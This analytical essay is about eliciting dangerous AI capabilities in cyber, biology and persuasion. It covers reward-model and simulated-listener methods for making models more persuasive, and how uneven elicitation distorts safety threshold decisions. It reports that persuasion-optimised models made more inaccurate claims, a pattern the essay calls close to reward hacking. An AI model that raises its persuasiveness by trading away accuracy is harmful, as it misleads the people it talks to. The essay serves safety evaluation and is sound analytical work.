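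However, the best prompt, which only told the model to lead with facts and evidence, did about as well. Finding that prompt also took experiments on thousands of people, since two strategies supported by earlier persuasion research, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than simply asking the model to be as persuasive as possible. But anyone can now reuse the prompt without repeating those experiments. The reward model only chose among replies to the same prompt, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across prompts would work better.

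### Why copying successful conversations failed

Persuasion differs most clearly from cyber in how little fine-tuning helped. In the CTF-Dojo experiments, fine-tuning on 486 successful runs raised a model's score on hacking exercises by about ten points. Fine-tuning on nearly 20 times as many successful conversations had almost no effect on persuasiveness.

Noise is a likely reason. Suppose the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 2 points and the measured changes have one of 20. The correlation between the two is then 0.1. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected conversations would look about 25 points better than average, but their true advantage would be 0.1 × 1.27 × 2, or about 0.25 points. The 2 points are a guess, so the close match with the measured 0.26 is partly luck. Still, a filter this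 noisy mostly keeps conversations with people who were going to change their answers anyway. A reward model learns from the same noisy outcomes, but it can average over thousands of similar replies.

The same noise makes it impractical to run reinforcement learning directly on people's answers. The earlier hypothetical run, with 204,800 attempts, would take about 31,000 hours of conversation, which a large company could afford. But with a correlation of 0.1, getting as clear a signal as an exact grader provides would take roughly a hundred times as many conversations, or about 20 million, whereas the three experiments drew on about 42,000 people.

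A reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, discussing this result in University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", but the gain came from the reward model, not from fine-tuning Llama. The reward model was a specially trained GPT-4o that chose Llama's replies at every turn, so somebody with only a laptop could not have reproduced the result. A smaller reward model might work too, but the experiments did not include one.

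### Why commercial models gained less

In the second experiment, the reward model chose among 12 replies and added nothing to commercial models (−0.08 points). In the third, which used 20 replies and a partly different set of models, it added 0.80 points. The 0.63 figure is a weighted average of these two results.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to choose from. By the earlier formula for selection, the best of 12 replies is expected to score about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.87. If a model's replies vary half as much, the gain from choosing among them also halves. The model would then have to draft about a thousand replies per turn, instead of 12, to get the original gain.

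Another possible reason is that the developers' own training had already captured much of the gain, as OpenAI's earlier training of gpt-oss may have done in cyber. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. That difference is larger than any gain from the reward model, and larger than the 3.19 points that the researchers' fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in training compute. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed, so it's impossible to tell whether the company trained for something close to persuasion or the gain was a side effect.

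Participants probably had not reached the limit of how far their views would shift. The researchers used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The reward model scored replies only for persuasion, and on the open-weight models, the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. That share was 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

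This is not quite reward hacking, because people really did change their answers more, but the reward left out accuracy, which a developer would care about. False claims don't seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The better explanation is that persuasive models make many more claims and become less accurate as they do. The score is still useful to an evaluator who wants to know how persuasive a model can be. But a developer who trained a chatbot this way would make it less accurate, and would not notice unless someone checked the facts separately.

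### Beating experts with a prompt

The best-known result on AI persuasion took much less elicitation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026), models competed with people who had strong incentives to win.

| Human persuaders | Effect on listeners' views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
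| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The six models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 study, and describe no persuasion training or selection among replies. Superhuman persuasion in text therefore needed only a prompt, though one that earlier experiments on people had identified. The models' average effect, about 13 points, is also a poor estimate of the most they could do, because CTF evaluators would try more than one prompt and one attempt.

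The models' advantage came mostly from speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and pace, the models only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. This supports the general-ability view, because a model can recall facts and write quickly without any training in persuasion.

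It also suggests that counting checkable claims could substitute for measuring persuasion directly. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of these claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and a language model can count them in seconds. But neither study trained a model to maximise that count, and optimising hard enough for it would probably produce lists of facts that people don't want to read.

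A change in stated opinion is a proxy for a change in behavior. Earlier research had found that a model's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, so the researchers switched to a prompt about what each gift achieves for a test with real donations. Claude Opus 4.6 raised giving by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. A reward model trained on opinions might have picked the wrong replies for this task.

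The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation test, the models had no detectable effect on a new donation. An evaluator who wanted to reward lasting change would have to wait months for each grade, so persuasion would lose its main advantage over biology, which is faster grading.

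Data of this kind is also harder to get than cyber data. Developers can draw on tens of thousands of publicly documented software flaws, but the researchers released only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the rest to be shared, partly because the conversations contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with outcomes could help someone train a persuasion model.

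### Training against simulated listeners

A language model that plays the listener would remove most of these obstacles. It answers in seconds, doesn't require consent, and can start every conversation from the same state.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade a larger one, which rated its own support for a claim from 1 to 7. Over three rounds of argument, the small model moved the larger one's rating by 0.38 points on average, up from 0.21 before training. Training also improved its results with two models it had not trained against, which is some evidence that it did not just learn the quirks of one model.

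The choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before any training, the same persuader moved a Mistral model by 1.34 points, over six times as much as it moved the Llama listener. If two language models differ this much, there is little reason to expect either to respond like a person. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether the simulated listener's changes of mind looked reasonable, but did not test whether the trained model was better at persuading humans.

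A more elaborate method comes from Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. Their simulated listener has a hidden psychological profile, such as a dislike of being pressured. After each of its replies, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of it, for example whether it now feels more open to the proposal. They take the probability it gives to "yes" minus the probability it gives to "no", and average over the questions to get a belief score B. The reward for turn t is

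$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

If the score rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the persuader earns 0.3 for that turn. A separate reward at the end depends mainly on whether the listener accepts.

This gives a persuader feedback along the way, as a computer system does for a hacking agent. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained only on how conversations ended and 25.8% for the best untrained model. But the listener was the same language model used in training, so these figures measure success against the simulator. Like a high rubric score for an untried protocol, they don't show whether the method works in practice.

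It is uncertain whether such simulators respond as people do. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), three annotators often could not reliably tell simulated conversations from human ones. But a simulator can sound human and still be persuaded by different arguments than people are. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) used rewards predicted from real conversations about giving to charity. The predictions were better than chance for how much people gave and whether they changed their minds, but not for whether they would agree to donate, so a model trained on that last reward would mostly learn from noise.

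*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, matching simulated listeners to human participants. The simulated changes of view were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones only when the simulated listeners started with realistic opinions. Evaluators could get those opinions by surveying people first, which takes far less work than having people talk to every version of a model. Liu and colleagues instead based their listeners' profiles on psychological theory and wrote their own rules for when a listener resists or is persuaded. A persuader could therefore learn to exploit rules that no real person follows.

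## How uneven elicitation distorts comparisons of risk between domains

Evaluators tend to stop eliciting capabilities earlier in domains where grading is expensive. Developers compare the scores in each domain with a risk threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the scores come from very different amounts of elicitation, the comparison can mislead even when every score is accurate.

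### Two scores of 30%

Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of cyber tasks and 30% on a set of biology tasks, and the developer's threshold is 50% for both. In cyber, the score was 12% after a week of prompting. The evaluators then tried new scaffolds, larger budgets and repeated sampling. The score reached 30% within 3,000 graded attempts and stayed there for another 2,000. In biology, the evaluators stopped after a week of prompting, with paid experts grading the answers.

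Both results are below the threshold, but nobody knows what more work would have added in biology. It might have added nothing. If it had helped as much as it did in cyber, the answer depends on what "as much" means:

| What the extra work does in both domains | Biology score |
|---|---|
| Adds 18 percentage points | 48% |
| Multiplies the odds of success by 3.1 | 57% |
| Multiplies the score by 2.5 | 75% |

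The biology score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the test gives little idea of how much better the model could do.

The cyber score is also a lower bound, because no number of failures proves that a model lacks an ability. But a flat curve is evidence that the model is near its limit, at least with the methods the evaluators tried. This evidence is stronger if several unrelated methods level off at the same point, as they did when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking. It is weaker if the evaluators used only one set-up, because scores can vary widely between set-ups. Published figures for GPT-5.5 on *ExploitBench*, for example, range from none of the 41 flaws to about 28.

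Under-elicitation can't make a model look more dangerous than it is. A finding that a model is above a threshold is therefore about equally reliable in cyber and biology, but a finding that it is below the threshold is less reliable in biology.

Grader error can also make a score too high. If the biology grader passes every correct answer but also passes 20% of the wrong ones, a graded score of 30% corresponds to a true success rate of only 12.5%. So a score from shallow elicitation and an unreliable grader can't be relied on even as a lower bound on capability.

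Comparisons within one domain are more reliable. If evaluators test two models in the same way and miss about the same amount of each model's ability, they will probably still rank the two correctly. Anthropic relied on such a comparison for Claude Opus 5. It judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5 in biology, so it ran only automated tests and skipped expert red-teaming and trials with people. The conclusion about Opus 5 therefore depends on how well Mythos 5's abilities were elicited earlier.

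A developer can also apply safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies the safeguards for that threshold. Under-elicitation therefore does little harm at that threshold. It matters more at the next one, which concerns replacing the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons, because Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross it.

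### Whether attackers face the same limits

Shallow elicitation may be the right amount in biology and persuasion, because people who want to misuse a model have no automatic grader there either. An evaluator who reported the best of fifty protocols would overstate the danger from someone who can't tell which protocol works. On this argument, evaluators should elicit cyber capabilities more deeply because attackers will, and the two scores of 30% are comparable after all, because each estimates what a real misuser could get out of the model.

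This is a good argument about novices, because the results professional evaluators get from a week of prompting probably overestimate what people like those in the laboratory trial would achieve alone.

The argument is weaker for people with money. Anthropic defines its higher biology threshold in terms of "a well-resourced team", which could presumably pay for experiments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives an idea of what a capable group might spend, although its concern there is protecting models from theft. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for one operation.

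That budget would cover several times the roughly £100,000 spent on conversations for the political persuasion reward model. In biology, it would pay for some experiments, but far too few to grade a whole training run. A funded team could therefore go well beyond a week of prompting but still fall far short of what an attacker can do with an automatic grader. To match that team, an evaluator would need to run a modest number of real experiments.

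Matching elicitation to one attacker also assumes that attackers don't benefit from each other's work. But anyone can copy a persuasion prompt that somebody else paid to find. Better methods often appear soon after a model's release, so the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave a buffer for them, to treat results as valid only for a limited time, or both.

The problem is worst for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone can fine-tune such a model and share the result, and that the developer has no reliable way to recall existing copies. The paper cites research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. A single group with a laboratory or a large survey budget could in principle do the expensive elicitation for everyone else. The developer of a closed model can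 still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it when somebody finds a better elicitation method.

Skill that models gain from general training is a smaller problem for the argument, because it can't change a model that is already released and developers can test the next one. But they may skip the expensive tests if the new model looks similar to the old one. General training can also make a biology result out of date even if nobody builds a better grader, as may have happened to the laboratory trial with novices.

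Uneven elicitation also distorts risk comparisons less if general ability is the main limit in every domain. In that case, a week of prompting would reveal most of what a model can do in biology, and thousands of graded attempts would raise its cyber score only a little. The invented example is based on the opposite assumption, since its cyber score more than doubled after the first week.

The argument therefore applies best to novices who use a closed model on their own. An evaluator who relies on it should say which attacker they have in mind, because the 30% estimate may be fair for a novice but far too low for a funded team.

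### What frameworks and standards require

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 guidance covers a range of attackers, from those who rely on common jailbreaks to those who can remove a model's safety training. It recommends testing versions of the model that rarely refuse, possibly with extra fine-tuning for the capability of concern. This gives the evaluator an advantage over most users, which brings the score closer to an upper bound. For small upgrades, the Forum suggests that developers may be able to estimate the gains from elicitation using earlier assessments. That is easier in cyber than in biology because evaluators have measured such gains many times in cyber.

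The EU code sets a more formal standard. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, match the relevant misusers' ability to elicit capabilities, minimise the risk that the model deceives the evaluators, and test the model with the tools its expected users will have. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and the code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These rules apply to harmful manipulation as well as to cyber attacks and biological weapons.

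Elicitation methods are much more advanced in cyber than in biology, so a developer could use state-of-the-art elicitation in both domains and still produce scores that are not comparable. Matching elicitation to what the assumed misuser could do is a better rule for comparing risks, but the developer decides who that misuser is when it writes the scenario.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, and to report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model. They must update the report if, for example, further training or a larger computing budget materially undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. For their most capable models, they must generally update it every six months. The public may see only a summary of the report.

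The code is voluntary, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Companies' own safety frameworks are often too vague to hold the companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, and the median score was 18%.

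The most detailed proposal for public reporting covers only chemistry and biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should disclose about each benchmark. For full credit on elicitation, a report must describe the prompts, tools, scaffold, sampling and any fine-tuning in detail, and give the limits on time or tokens. It must also state how many runs the developer made and, for open-ended answers, how well the graders agreed or how the developer checked an automatic grader.

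McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect of elicitation with an invented model that scores 47.3% in its standard set-up and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. Their criteria include results under other test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, though a change in sampling alone usually doesn't count. The criteria don't include whether scores had levelled off, so a developer could get full credit even if readers can't tell whether more elicitation would raise the score.

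The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, including discarded ones. It also warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. But its guidance does not cover trials with people and refers readers elsewhere for much of what is specific to agents, so it offers limited help in comparing a hacking agent with a laboratory study.

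### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute summarised the elicitation that eight developers had reported for their leading models. Five had reported none. The table shows the cyber and weapons entries for the other three.

| Model | Cyber | Biological and other weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, scaffolding, a code editor and a terminal | pass@5 on long virology tasks, tools, prompts revised after failures, a version without refusals |
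| GPT-5 | pass@12 on CTFs and cyber ranges, tools | Methods listed, but not matched to particular tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts, scaffolding, tools, prompting | Prompting |

The reported numbers of attempts are higher in cyber, as we would expect if automatic grading makes elicitation easier. But even 50 attempts is few when a program does the grading. The summary lists no elicitation for persuasion.

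*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed. Detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the less developed items in all three.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes a biology test in which the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and sampled eight attempts. The biotech company Dyno Therapeutics graded the results with the rubric it had used for 57 human participants.

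The result depends on how Anthropic combines the eight attempts. Anthropic compares the model's average with the human scores, and Opus 5's average passed the first benchmark, the 75th percentile of the participants. On one measure of prediction, though, a single attempt beat the best human. The average is a fair estimate for a user who can't tell good designs from bad ones, but the maximum is better for a team that could test all eight and pick the best. Cyber evaluations often report the maximum, as *ExploitBench* does with its best of three runs.

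Anthropic used the same time and token limits in this test for a later model, Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not cross the higher biology threshold, but suggests that a million tokens was too few. At the price it cites, a million tokens cost about $50, and it estimates that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. The wages it quotes imply six to fifteen times as many, not counting the cost of the graphics processor. It recommends that Anthropic raise the budget, show how the score changes with more computing, or justify the limit. The UK AI Security Institute allowed fifty times as many tokens per attempt on its cyber tasks, and scores were still rising.

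The same review found that the biology decision for Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on human judgement, possibly from fewer than ten experts. For cyber, Anthropic could show that Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5 on almost every test it reported, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Some of the difference between the domains is deliberate. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores on its biology tests and bars them from training on any part of the tests, so developers can't use even a fast grader as a training signal. Missing details in a public report may also reflect caution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends sharing information widely only when there is high confidence that doing so would not be hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the sensitive parts to an independent body, which can then confirm in the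 report that the work was thorough.

### A table for comparing domains

Five entries for each domain would let readers judge whether two scores are comparable. The table lists them for Claude Mythos Preview on *ExploitBench*, as tested by Lee and Brumley, and for Claude Opus 5 on the RNA task. An empty cell means the evaluators' description gives no figure or result.

| What to report | Cyber: *ExploitBench* | Biology: RNA prediction and design |
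|---|---|---|
| Methods used | Up to 300 turns per run, best of three runs | Minimal prompting, two hours of tool use, a million tokens, average of eight attempts |
| Graded attempts | 123 runs (three on each of 41 flaws), with unlimited submissions in each | 8 |
| Grader error | None of 429 submissions with leaked or guessed values passed, but the final check rejects some working exploits | |
| Whether scores had levelled off | | |
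| Distance from grade to real outcome | Real browser engine with its sandbox on, but no test of stealth or of keeping access | Work on a computer only, which Anthropic calls "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel sequences |

Neither evaluation fits the invented example neatly. The cyber test has far more graded runs in total, but only because it has 41 tasks. The biology evaluators made eight attempts per task, compared with three in the cyber test.

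Neither the *ExploitBench* results nor the RNA task results show whether scores had levelled off. For *ExploitBench*, the evidence from the turn limit is only suggestive. Anthropic also tried the RNA task with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, but it also gave the model eight reports from earlier attempts, so any gain could have come from the reports rather than the larger budget.

The work of grading does not explain this gap in the biology column. If Anthropic repeated the eight attempts at two larger budgets without the reports, Dyno would have only 16 more results to grade.
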